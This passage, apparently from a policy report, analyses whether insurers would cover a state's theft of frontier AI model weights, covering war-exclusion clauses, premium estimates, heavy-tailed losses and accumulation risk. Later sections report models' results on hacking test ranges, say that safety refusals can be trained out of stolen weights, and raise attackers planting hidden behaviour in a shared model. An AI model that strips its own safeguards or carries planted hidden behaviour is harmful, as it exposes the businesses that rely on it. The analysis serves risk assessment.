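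An insurer could respond that the intruders manipulated information, since intruders nearly always change something, if only by installing their own software or deleting the logs of their visit. The original clause also excludes losses that result "directly or indirectly" from a cyber operation. The lab would reply that its loss came from the copying and would have been the same if the logs had survived. American courts usually read unclear exclusions narrowly, so the lab seems to have the better argument.

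The revision ended this argument. The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023), or LMA 5564A, adds "copy" and "remove" to its definition of a cyber operation. A state that only copies the weights has now carried out a cyber operation, and the clause excludes the resulting losses. The other revised clauses contain the same words, but under LMA 5566 and 5567 a peacetime theft stays covered unless it does major harm to a country.

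Some of the other changes help policyholders. The revised clauses exclude only "that part" of a loss that arises from a cyber operation, and the phrase "directly or indirectly" now applies only to war. The Lloyd's Market Association also dropped an exclusion for retaliation between seven named countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Under that exclusion, which appeared in *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* (2021), an insurer could have refused to cover any theft that looked like retaliation for an earlier American operation.

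The definition also requires the use of a computer, so it may not apply to every theft by a human spy. An employee who copies the weights for a foreign intelligence service is using a computer at the direction of a state, so LMA 5564A would exclude the loss. Someone who carries a storage drive out of the building may not be using a computer. A lab could try to claim on that basis, though an insurer would probably reply that the thief's employers would eventually have to use one to read the drive.

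### Can a quiet theft do major harm to a state?

LMA 5565, 5566 and 5567 all exclude losses from a cyber operation that makes a country an "impacted state". The Lloyd's Market Association's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* (2023), or LMA 5567A, defines this as a country where a cyber operation has had a "major detrimental impact" on its functioning, by disrupting an essential service such as banking, health care or utilities, or on its security or defence.

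A theft that leaves every computer running disrupts no essential service, so an insurer would have to rely on the exclusion's wording about security or defence. If the stolen model was very good at finding unknown software flaws, or the armed forces were using it, the insurer could argue that the country became much less safe as soon as a hostile state had a copy. The clause does not require the harm to be visible or anything to stop working. Simmons & Simmons ask how long an impairment must last to count, and whether the exclusion still applies if the country quickly restores its security. For stolen weights, the answers favour the insurer, because nobody can take the copy back.

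The lab's argument looks stronger. "Major" is a demanding standard, and Lockton describes the thresholds as intentionally stringent. Until someone uses the model, the harm is only potential. The insurer would also need evidence, and the best evidence would be a government's admission that the theft of one company's model had seriously damaged national defence. A quiet theft would therefore probably stay covered under LMA 5566 and 5567, though the theft of a model with important military uses could be a close case.

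The state's later use of the stolen model could change the answer. If the state used the model to shut down hospitals across a country, that attack would be a new cyber operation and could easily meet the threshold. The exclusion would then apply to losses from the attack, including any claims the hospitals brought against the lab.

It is less clear whether the exclusion would also apply to the cost of investigating the theft. An insurer could argue that the theft made the attack possible and so caused the harm to the country. The lab would answer that the theft and the attack were separate operations, perhaps a year apart, and that its response costs arose only from the theft. The clause sets no time limit. By the time of the attack, the insurer might already have paid those costs and would have to try to recover the money.

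The exception in LMA 5567 for systems outside the harmed country would help only in some cases. If a state stole weights from servers in the United States and used them to cripple another country, the exception would preserve cover for effects on the lab's American systems, but not clearly for claims by the foreign victims, because their losses are not effects on the lab's computers. If the United States were the country harmed, the exception would not help a lab with all its servers there.

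### Who has to prove what

Once a policyholder shows that a loss falls within its policy, the insurer must prove that an exclusion applies, as the New Jersey appeals court explained in Merck's case. In an American civil case, the insurer normally needs to show only that a state was more likely than not responsible. But it needs evidence it can use in court, and much of what governments know about foreign spies is secret.

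The 2021 clauses gave most weight to whether the government of the country where the hacked computers were located had blamed another state for the attack. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference that a state was responsible, and it did not have to pay. If the government took too long or never named a culprit, the insurer had to prove state involvement with other evidence. A lab with this clause could be without insurance money in the first weeks after a theft, when it most needed to pay investigators.

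The 2023 A versions removed the freeze on payment. Both sides must consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" they have, which may include an official accusation, and the insurer still bears the burden of proof. The B versions do not mention attribution, so the ordinary rules apply. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), syndicates that use a B version must explain to Lloyd's how they expect to handle attribution.

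These rules give a lab with LMA 5564A a financial incentive to leave the thief unidentified. Its policy may pay for an investigation, but the investigators' report could provide the evidence that defeats the claim. The lab might still want to blame a foreign intelligence service publicly, since that is less embarrassing than losing a model to an amateur, but an insurer could cite any such statement against the lab.

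### Wordings from other large insurers

Several large insurers have written their own clauses, and the differences matter for espionage. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) uses the "impacted state" test but keeps the older definition of a cyber operation, which does not include copying. After a quiet theft, a lab could therefore argue that the exclusion does not apply because copying is not a cyber operation and, even if it were, the theft did no major harm to a country.

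Chubb's test depends on how governments react. As Jenner & Block summarise it, the clause excludes a state's attack if it leads to a declaration of war or the use of force, or if the UN Security Council cites the attack when authorising force or sanctions. Governments rarely respond to spying with force, and China and Russia can veto Security Council resolutions, so the clause would almost never exclude a quiet theft.

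Some clauses from AIG and Zurich make an exception for attacks that affect only the policyholder, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's list. Under those clauses, the theft of one lab's weights should remain covered even if it damaged national security. But if the intruders came in through a cloud provider and also affected its other customers, an insurer could argue that the exception does not apply.

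### Three thefts

The table shows how four of these clauses apply to three versions of the theft in the running example. In each version, nobody has yet used the stolen model to attack a country.

| Thief | LMA 5564A | LMA 5566A | Munich Re | Chubb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state intelligence service | Excluded, if the insurer proves it | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
| A state's contractor, who also resells the weights | Excluded, if the insurer proves that the state directed or controlled the theft | Probably covered | Probably covered | Covered |
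| Never identified | Covered, perhaps after a delay | Covered | Covered | Covered |

If an intelligence service steals the weights and keeps them, the insurer pays either $125 million of the $2.15 billion loss or nothing, depending on which clause the policy uses.

The contractor is the hardest case. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company. They alleged that it broke into some targets at the request of Chinese security agencies and into others on its own initiative, then tried to sell those agencies what it had found. LMA 5564A applies only if the contractor acted "at the direction of, or under the control of" a state. A theft that an agency ordered would meet this test even if the contractor secretly sold a second copy, but a theft that the contractor planned alone would not, even if an agency later bought the weights. Both thefts could look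 identical in the lab's logs, so the insurer would need to know what passed between the contractor and the agency.

Resale creates another dispute. Suppose criminals buy the second copy and use it for fraud, and the victims sue the lab. Under LMA 5564A, the insurer could argue that the claims arise from the original theft, which a state ordered. Its case would be much weaker under LMA 5566A, because the criminals' fraud is not a cyber operation and the theft alone probably did no major harm to a country.

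If nobody identifies the thief, the insurer cannot prove that a state was involved, so the exclusion fails. But Lockton warns that gathering evidence can delay payment to the lab, and Simmons & Simmons expect some insurers to advance the cost of responding to the theft while reserving the right to refuse the claim later.

The burden of proof could therefore preserve much of the cover that LMA 5564A appears to remove. If the insurer could prove a state's involvement in half of the thefts that states commit, the yearly chance of an excluded theft in the running example would be 2%, and the chance of a covered theft would be 3%. The lab would have less cover as governments and investigators became better at identifying hackers.

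### Insurers' case and policyholders' objections

Lloyd's defends its requirement in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024) by arguing that states may attack to disrupt other countries, and so may design their attacks to cause failures across many businesses at once. Clearer wording also addresses the criticism by the trial judge in Merck's case that insurers had never updated their exclusion. A policyholder who reads LMA 5564A would struggle to argue that they didn't expect it to apply to hacking.

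Lawyers for policyholders think the change reduces cover. In *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions* (2022), Anderson Kill accuses Lloyd's of trying to broaden the traditional war exclusion. Jenner & Block worries that companies could be left without adequate insurance for devastating attacks, and notes that the industry has called for government support, which already exists for terrorism. The broker Marsh negotiated with Munich Re over its clause because it did not want insurers to accidentally exclude attacks unrelated to war.

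For the theft of one lab's weights, the policyholders have the better argument. Lloyd's accepts that some state-backed attacks do not threaten many businesses at once, and copying one company's files does not pose that threat. LMA 5564 still excludes such a theft. Bateman, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, criticised war clauses for excluding both too much and too little, and explored an exclusion for cyber catastrophes instead. An exclusion based on the size of an event would leave a quiet theft covered whoever the thief was, but would remove cover if the stolen model later caused a catastrophe.

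No known court ruling applies the new clauses to a theft of this kind. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons described cyber wordings as largely untested. Lockton knew of no insurer that had refused a claim under a cyber policy because of a war exclusion. The Lloyd's Market Association does not advise on whether the clauses it lists will be effective.

From January 2025, Lloyd's barred syndicates from covering wartime state attacks outside the warring countries unless they sell that cover separately and explicitly. In August 2026, the trade magazine Intelligent Insurer reported in *Cyber war cover makes a comeback* that this cover was returning. A lab offered such a policy would need to check that it also covers a state copying its models in peacetime, the theft the lab has most reason to expect.

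## Can anyone estimate the risk well enough to set a premium?

Probably nobody can estimate, even to within a factor of ten, the yearly chance that a state will steal a frontier model's weights. An insurer could still set a premium for the policy in the running example, because the $300 million limit caps its loss if the estimate is wrong. But much of that premium would compensate the insurer for holding capital and for its uncertainty, and little would reflect what it knows about the lab.

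### From expected payout to premium

The calculation starts with what the insurer expects to pay if a theft happens. In 97% of thefts the lab owes outsiders nothing, either because the thief harms nobody or because courts do not hold the lab liable, and the insurer pays $125 million towards the response. In the other 3%, the victims' claim uses up the rest of the policy limit and the insurer pays $300 million. (One theft in ten harms outsiders, and the lab is liable in 30% of those cases.) The expected payout after a theft is therefore:

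0.97 × $125 million + 0.03 × $300 million = $130.25 million

With a 5% yearly chance of theft, the pure premium is about $6.5 million. If the policy excludes theft by states, only the 1% chance of theft by criminals remains, and the pure premium falls to about $1.3 million. That assumes the insurer can always prove a state was responsible when one was. If it could prove this only half the time, the yearly chance of a covered theft would be 3% and the pure premium would be $3.9 million.

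Harm to outsiders hardly affects these figures. The possibility of a $20 billion disaster accounts for $5.25 million of the expected payout, or about 4%, because courts rarely hold the lab liable and, when they do, the policy limit excludes nearly all of the loss. The premium would be the same if the harm were $200 billion.

On top of the pure premium, the insurer charges for its expenses and for two kinds of risk that Biener and colleagues distinguish: losses fluctuate from year to year even if the insurer has the right probability, and the probability may be wrong. The insurer needs capital to absorb the fluctuations. European rules require enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. This policy alone would require about $125 million, because the annual chance of a theft is more than 1 in 200, while the annual chance of a $300 million payout is no more than that.

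If investors want an 8% return on that capital, or $10 million a year, and expenses take 20% of the premium (both percentages are invented), the premium is ($6.5 million + $10 million) ÷ 0.8, or about $20.6 million. Without cover for state theft, it is about $14.1 million. Excluding state theft removes four-fifths of the expected payout but only about a third of the premium, because the insurer needs the same capital either way. An insurer with many other policies would need less capital for this one, provided they did not all suffer losses together.

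### If the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten

The table shows how the pure premium changes if the true chance of theft is one-tenth or ten times the figure used in the running example.

| Chance of theft | Pure premium, state theft excluded | Pure premium, state theft covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | $0.13 million (0.1% a year) | $0.65 million (0.5% a year) |
| As in the running example | $1.3 million (1% a year) | $6.5 million (5% a year) |
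| Ten times higher | $13 million (10% a year) | $65 million (50% a year) |

An insurer that was unsure which of the three rows was right would have to charge more than the middle figure. If it considered the rows equally likely, the average chance of theft, including theft by states, would be 18.5%, and the pure premium would be $24 million, nearly four times the middle figure. The premium rises because an estimate that is ten times too low costs the insurer far more than one that is ten times too high would save it. A cautious insurer would therefore quote a price that a lab confident in its own security would find absurdly high.

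### Almost no claims history

Insurers normally narrow such a range with past claims. No one has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier lab's leading model, and even the records of ordinary hacking are sparse. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, started with 132,126 events from a leading industry database, but only 3,792, less than 3%, had both a loss figure and basic facts about the company. More than a third of these concerned the unauthorised disclosure or use of people's personal information. They also note that companies are reluctant to report incidents and that reports arrive late.

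There are so few frontier labs that new evidence would come slowly. Suppose an insurer follows five labs for two years and hears of no thefts. If each lab had a 50% chance of theft every year, the probability of this record would be about one in a thousand, so the insurer could safely reject a chance that high. But the probability would be 60% if the yearly chance were 5%, and 95% if it were 0.5%. The insurer would have little basis for choosing between those two rates, even though one implies a premium ten times the other.

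### Thefts that nobody notices

Even this modest inference fails if labs miss most thefts. If each lab had a 50% yearly chance of theft but noticed only one theft in ten, the probability of hearing of no thefts for two years would again be 60%. A lab with no known thefts may have good security or poor monitoring, so one that seldom looks for intruders could seem a better risk than one that monitors closely.

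An insurer can partly avoid the problem by pricing reported thefts instead of all thefts. It pays no investigators or lawyers for a theft that the lab never discovers. If a theft is discovered three years later, after the policy has ended, the cost generally falls on whichever insurer covers the lab by then, or on the lab alone if the new policy excludes intrusions that began before a stated date.

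A new insurer without such a clause covers thefts that happened before its policy began. At the running example's rate of 4% a year, there is nearly a one in five chance that a state has stolen the lab's weights at least once in the past five years. A defector's testimony or a better detection tool could expose several old thefts in the same policy year. An old theft might cost less than a recent one, since the lab may have retired the models, but the insurer would be paying for years in which it received no premium.

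### Attackers and tools that change

A thief who finds one route closed looks for another, whereas a hurricane does not change course because homeowners have fitted stronger roofs. Records of how past thefts happened therefore become less useful once labs act on them. Criminals who want something to sell may turn to a less protected company, while an intelligence service that wants one particular model has more reason to keep trying. An insurer could therefore offer a discount for better security with some confidence if it covered only theft by criminals, but with much less if it covered theft by states.

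Victims also adapt, which can limit losses. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, point out that during the NotPetya attack, companies that had not yet been infected heard the news and switched off their computers. Such reactions depend on someone noticing the attack, so they would do little to limit losses from a model that is copied undetected.

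The tools available to attackers and defenders can change within a policy year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report with contributors from insurers, brokers and AI labs, says that the length of task an AI agent can complete alone is doubling about every four months. At that pace, it grows eightfold over a one-year policy. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An insurer that had set a lab's premium in January based on the previous year's attacks would have been relying on outdated evidence by spring. The premium would not necessarily have been too low, since labs could use the same abilities to find and fix their own flaws.

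Trout and colleagues conclude that the usual approach to a new risk, offering a little cover and expanding it as claims accumulate, will not work for AI agents because the data will always lag behind. They propose using test results instead of a claims history. Their proposal concerns errors by AI agents, but an insurer could apply it to theft by hiring specialists to try to steal a lab's weights. The insurer would learn much more about the risk from attackers with the testers' skill and budget than about the risk from an intelligence service that can spend two years placing an employee inside the lab.

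### Putting a value on the model

The premiums above exclude the lost value of a stolen model, as standard policies do. If a lab negotiated cover for it, the insurer would have to appraise the model. The appraisal matters less when the policy's limit is low. In the running example, any theft would cost the lab at least $2.15 billion, so the insurer would pay the full $300 million limit. If the policy covered state theft, the pure premium would be $15 million whether the model was worth $2 billion or $10 billion.

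The appraisal matters if the lab wants its whole loss covered, or if the model loses most of its value before the theft. The pure premium for covering the entire $2.125 billion that remains after the retention would be about $106 million a year, and an error in the appraisal would change that premium almost in proportion. Insurers of ships and works of art often agree on a value with the owner in advance. For a model, the agreed value would have to fall on a schedule during the year, or the lab could collect more for an obsolete model than it was worth.

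### When the average loss may be infinite

The example so far has used a few fixed sizes of loss. Real cyber losses vary enormously, and the average of past losses may not reliably predict future ones.

Researchers often describe such losses with a power law. In its simplest form, the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and α, the tail index, measures how quickly large losses become rare. If α is above 1, the average loss is αm/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. When α is 0.74, for example, losses ten times as large are only 5.5 times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the average than the one before.

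Real losses cannot be infinite, because the world has a finite amount of money, but *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) defends models with an infinite expected loss on the grounds that they often fit the data better. In practice, the average of past losses may never settle. It can look stable for years and then jump after one huge loss, and a later loss may be even larger.

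Most of the studies of cyber losses point to an infinite average. Chen and Wang cite two studies that put the tail index between 0.6 and 0.7. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) reports about 0.7 for the number of personal records lost per breach. Malavasi and colleagues also found mostly infinite averages across incident types and industries, and warned that this could make cyber risk uninsurable.

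The main contrary result comes from *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022), which analysed 60,985 complaints of financial damage to the French gendarmerie, the police force for rural and suburban areas. The paper estimated an index of 1.24, which gives a finite average loss but an infinite variance. A second method put the index close to 1, with a margin of error extending above and below 1. The complaints came largely from individuals and small businesses, and the paper treated any loss above about €10,000 as extreme, so the finding is weak evidence about losses at a frontier lab.

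Henderson and colleagues used an AI model to search insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once. They found more than 150 and measured each by its number of victims. The power law they fitted to these events has an index of 0.74. They are nevertheless optimistic, because they expect an event 100 times the size of the largest in their data, costing perhaps $200 billion, only once in about 206 years. That estimate is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 621 years when they repeated the calculation on resampled data. Two other curves, both with finite averages, fitted the data slightly better than the power law, but not by enough to choose between them.

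Only unlimited cover requires a finite average loss, although Dacorogna and colleagues call one a necessary condition for insurability. The table gives the average payout per loss if the smallest loss is $1 million and losses follow a power law with either of two indices from these studies.

| Most the insurer will pay for one loss | Average payout, index 0.74 | Average payout, index 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
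| $300 million | $14.1 million | $4.1 million |
| $3 billion | $28.0 million | $4.6 million |
| $20 billion | $47.7 million | $4.8 million |
| No limit | Infinite | $5.2 million |

With a $300 million limit, choosing the wrong index changes the average payout by a factor of 3.4, which is a serious error but smaller than the uncertainty about how often thefts happen. With a $20 billion limit, the factor is about ten. Heavy tails therefore make it very hard to price a policy large enough to compensate the victims of a disaster, but they don't prevent an insurer from selling a small one.

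### Two assessments under Berliner's criteria

Two published assessments use Berliner's nine criteria for insurability. Biener and colleagues assessed cyber risk in 2015, and the Geneva Association assessed generative AI in 2025. The second deals with risks to businesses that use AI, such as false outputs and copyright claims, but not with stolen weights.

| Criterion | Cyber risk, 2015 | Generative AI, 2025 |
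|---|---|---|
| Randomness of loss | Problematic: linked losses, scarce data, changing risk | Hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | Not problematic | Among the three most serious problems |
| Average loss per event | Not problematic | Among the three most serious problems |
| Loss exposure | Not problematic | Too little data now, enough losses expected in the medium term |
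| Information asymmetry | Problematic | Among the three most serious problems |
| Premium | Decreasingly problematic | May be too high for small businesses |
| Cover limits | Problematic | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Less problematic | Some cover may conflict with social norms |
| Legal restrictions | Less problematic | Unsettled law on copyright, liability and AI |

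The assessments disagree most about the size of losses. Biener and colleagues were not worried about size because past cyber losses were smaller than other operational losses, such as fraud and legal penalties, which averaged about $100 million in the same database. The Geneva Association considered possible future losses, such as those from a faulty AI system harming patients on a large scale. Looking at possible losses seems the better method for a risk that has barely begun to produce claims, though it relies more on the assessor's imagination.

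Both papers list information asymmetry among the main obstacles. It would be severe for model theft, since a lab knows far more about its security than an insurer can learn from a questionnaire. Model theft also looks worse than cyber risk or generative AI on loss exposure. Cyber insurers see many claims every year, and the Geneva Association expects the same of generative AI before long. But with only a handful of frontier labs, there may never be enough thefts of weights for conventional statistics. The association advises insurers to start with scenarios and pilot products instead of waiting for perfect data.

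### Have insurers priced risks like this before?

Insurers have often sold cover for rare disasters despite having very little data. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews several cases and concludes that insurers price a danger competently once they have recognised it, even if its probability is uncertain, but fail badly with dangers that have not occurred to them. Trout works for the AI insurer AIUC.

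Nuclear power is his best example. A 1981 study found that the premiums American reactors paid implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while the official estimate was once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. But premiums include charges for capital and uncertainty, so a frequency inferred from them will be too high unless the calculation removes those charges. The insurers may have been right partly because they were cautious. They also limited how much they would cover. After inflation, the American nuclear pool has not substantially raised its maximum cover since 1957, when a federal law provided government backing for larger losses. Chen and Wang cite tail indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for the cost of nuclear accidents, much the same as for cyber losses. An index below 1 implies an infinite average loss, yet insurers still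 cover a small first slice of nuclear losses.

Insurers have covered satellites since the 1960s, when there had been few launches to learn from. But owners and insurers can agree on what a satellite cost, engineers can examine the rocket's design and test records, and a failed launch is usually obvious within minutes. A nuclear accident is also hard to miss. Rockets and reactors also don't look for weaknesses in their own safeguards, as an AI model might.

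Terrorism is the closer comparison because terrorists choose their targets and adapt. Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The 11 September attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply, and at Chicago's O'Hare Airport the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Specialist firms have since built models of terrorism risk. According to Trout, underwriters have great doubts about these models but consider them better than nothing.

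By his test, insurers are better placed to cover weight theft than they were to cover terrorism in 2001, because they already know about the risk. He accepts that they would struggle to price the technical risk of each frontier lab, since nearly all the expertise is inside the labs. But he argues that they could still set rough prices from facts that are easy to check, such as the size of a lab's operations, and refuse cover to labs that lack basic protections. Such prices may well keep an insurer solvent if it sells policies with small limits, but they would not distinguish a lab that could keep out an intelligence service from one that could not.

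Model theft also differs from terrorism in that insurers may not know it has happened. On September 11, 2001, insurers learned that they had been charging too little, and they raised their prices within months. An insurer that covered theft by states could collect premiums for ten years without a claim and still not know whether it had been charging too much or whether the weights had been stolen in the first year.

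## Would one stolen model cause losses under many policies at once?

A thief could use one stolen model to attack thousands of companies, many of which have insurance against hacking. Those companies' insurers would have to pay even if they had never insured an AI lab. Losses could also fall under many policies if an attacker tampered with a widely used model or broke into several labs through a shared supplier. None of this is known to have happened on a large scale. The closest precedents are NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Insurers absorbed both, but neither involved an attacker with a capable AI model.

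### Why a little correlation matters

The premium for the lab in the running example depended partly on whether the insurer's other policies would suffer losses in the same year. Suppose an insurer has n customers, and each one's yearly loss has the same standard deviation, s. Suppose too that the losses of any two customers have a correlation of r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The variance of the average loss per customer (the square of its standard deviation) is:

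s²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)r]

Adding customers shrinks the 1/n term, which comes from each customer's own luck, but it does not remove the term with r, which comes from what the customers have in common. In a group of 1,000, the sum contains 1,000 terms for individual customers and 999,000 for how one customer's losses move with another's.

With 1,000 customers and no correlation, the standard deviation of the average is about 3% of s. If r is 0.05, it is about 23% of s, and adding customers cannot bring it below about 22%. At that correlation, an insurer with 1,000 customers is no safer than it would be with 20 uncorrelated ones.

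Suppose each of the 1,000 customers has a 1% chance each year of making a $1 million claim. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year whether or not the claims are correlated, but the standard deviation is about $3 million if the claims are independent and about $22 million if r is 0.05. A correlation that small is easy to overlook. Here, when one customer claims, the chance that any other particular customer also claims is about 6% instead of 1%.

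### Five labs make a poor pool

An insurer that covered only frontier labs would have trouble even if thefts were independent. If it sold the running example's policy to five labs at the $20.6 million premium worked out earlier, it would collect $103 million a year. One theft that harmed no outsiders would cost it $125 million, and the chance of at least one theft in a year would be about 23%.

Thefts from different labs are also unlikely to be independent. The labs rent computing power from some of the same cloud companies and use much of the same software. An intelligence service that found an unknown flaw in that software could use it against all the labs before anyone fixed it. A model stolen from one lab might also help the thief break into the others. Suppose there are five labs, and their losses have equal standard deviations. If the losses are uncorrelated, the standard deviation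 of the average loss is 45% of a single lab's. If the correlation between any two labs' losses is 0.25 (an invented figure), it is 63%.

The five policy limits cap insurers' losses from this kind of accumulation at $1.5 billion. Insurers can split a sum like that among themselves, as they do for satellites and nuclear reactors. The other two kinds of accumulation are harder to limit because they involve policies that insurers have already sold to other customers.

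### Attacks on companies that have nothing to do with the lab

An insurer that refuses to cover any AI lab could still face losses from a stolen model through the cyber policies it sells to ordinary businesses. If it had sold 10,000 of these policies, a thief used the model to break into 5% of the businesses, and the average claim was $1 million, the insurer would pay $500 million. That is more than the $300 million limit on the lab policy it turned down. A general liability policy might exclude AI, but a cyber policy usually pays for unauthorised access whatever tool the intruder used. If a state carried out the attacks, a war exclusion might apply.

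Insurers began to worry about this in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected companies because of its hacking ability. Tristan Fletcher, who runs the insurance company ChAI Protect, told Insurance Times that when many firms use the same software, AI turns one vulnerability into "a portfolio-level event". Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon predicted that other developers would match the model within months and that some would be less careful.

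Later that spring, Anthropic was investigating reports of unauthorised access to the Mythos preview, according to Snape's *How Anthropic’s Mythos is fueling cyber risk aggregation fears*. There was no evidence of malicious use. Another broker told Snape that some insurers were already capping AI-related losses.

### What advanced models can do in an attack

The best public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must break into without human help. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32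 steps. The institute estimated that the whole attack would take a person about 20 hours.

By December the AI Security Institute had a much harder cyber range, Zero Energy, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time.

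At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million. A criminal group could recover that sum with one or two large ransoms.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several things that protect real companies but were missing from the test. No security team was watching the network, so the result does not show whether the models could avoid detection. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. But the institute called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and many of an insurer's customers are less well defended than Zero Energy was.

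In another outside test, the security firm Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but could not break into fully hardened ones. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters a great deal for losses under many policies at once, because an attacker who wants to hit thousands of companies has to avoid being caught at the first few. Once an attack is detected, security firms share warnings and software makers issue fixes.

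### What would hold a thief back?

The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so the results may come close to showing what a thief could do, but they don't show what a paying customer can do. OpenAI says Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the company monitors high-risk accounts more closely. That monitoring would not cover a stolen copy. The copy would still be trained to refuse such requests, but someone who has the weights can train much of that behavior away.

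A thief would face practical limits on using a stolen model for many attacks at once. Running a frontier model takes expensive chips, and running hundreds of copies takes many of them. A state could use its own data centres, but criminals would have to rent or hijack computing power, and a cloud company might notice. They would also need people to negotiate ransoms and launder the proceeds, unless they automated that too. An intelligence service might be able to launch a mass attack but not want to, since thousands of break-ins would reveal what it had stolen.

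A stolen model also becomes outdated as the lab trains better ones, which defenders can use to find and fix the flaws that the old one exploits. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). But fixes help only the companies that install them, and attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was.

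### How much does theft add when open models are close behind?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not quite as good at hacking as the frontier labs' own models. If they were, a theft would add almost nothing to insurers' risk. The AI Security Institute found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed ones released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, puts a newer open model six to seven months behind.

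Open models are also cheap to run. A long cyber-range run cost the institute about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude models, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task but complied when the testers asked again.

Criminals are already using the AI models available to them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as of September, there had been record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that two months later the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which exploited well-known weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access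 to closed ones. Most of the increase in ordinary cyber claims will therefore probably happen whether or not anyone steals a frontier model.

A theft adds a head start of perhaps half a year, about half the term of a yearly policy. That can matter a lot when models improve this fast. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on Zero Energy, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which the institute tested only four months after Sol came out, succeeded every time. The head start would be longer if the thief took an unreleased model, since the published gaps are measured from release dates.

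Insurers can also handle a gradual increase in attacks more easily than a sudden one. Trevor Jones, a consultant to insurers, told Snape that he expects claims to become more frequent before they become more severe. An insurer can respond to more frequent claims by raising its prices at the next renewal. It can't do that in time if a thief uses a stolen model to find a flaw in widely used software and exploits it everywhere in one week. That would be a true accumulation, and it is where a few months' lead over defenders would help an attacker most.

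### When everyone uses the same tampered model

Tampering with a model can cause losses under many policies at once, even if the attacker never breaks into the policyholders' own systems. If an attacker planted hidden behaviour in a model that thousands of businesses used, the behaviour would reach all of them. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but cannot readily price an AI provider's mistake that harms many customers at the same time.

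Leung and colleagues call this risk "foundation model concentration", because so many businesses depend on a few providers, and consider it the one new problem in AI insurance. By their six criteria, the risk passes on randomness and on moral hazard, since customers cannot influence what happens inside the provider. It fails on independence, on maximum possible loss, and on price, because customers would not pay a premium that reflected the worst case. None of the products they surveyed covers losses that accumulate across many policyholders.

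Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can see where their customers' buildings are and how strong the wind was. For a faulty model, insurers have no equivalent of wind speed, and they may not know which customers use the model directly or through another company's software. They can cap what they pay for any one provider's failure, exclude such failures altogether, or try to sell policies to companies that use different providers.

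How many policyholders suffer losses also depends on the attacker's aims. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, which the American government attributed to Russian intelligence, hackers hid malicious code in software updates that about 18,000 organisations installed. They then broke into only around 100 companies and nine federal agencies, because they were spies who wanted to stay hidden. A spy who tampered with an AI model would have the same reason to be selective, but a saboteur would not.

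### What comparable events have cost

The White House put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which compiles loss estimates for insurers, estimated the insured part at more than $3 billion. Most of the insured loss fell on general property policies like Merck's.

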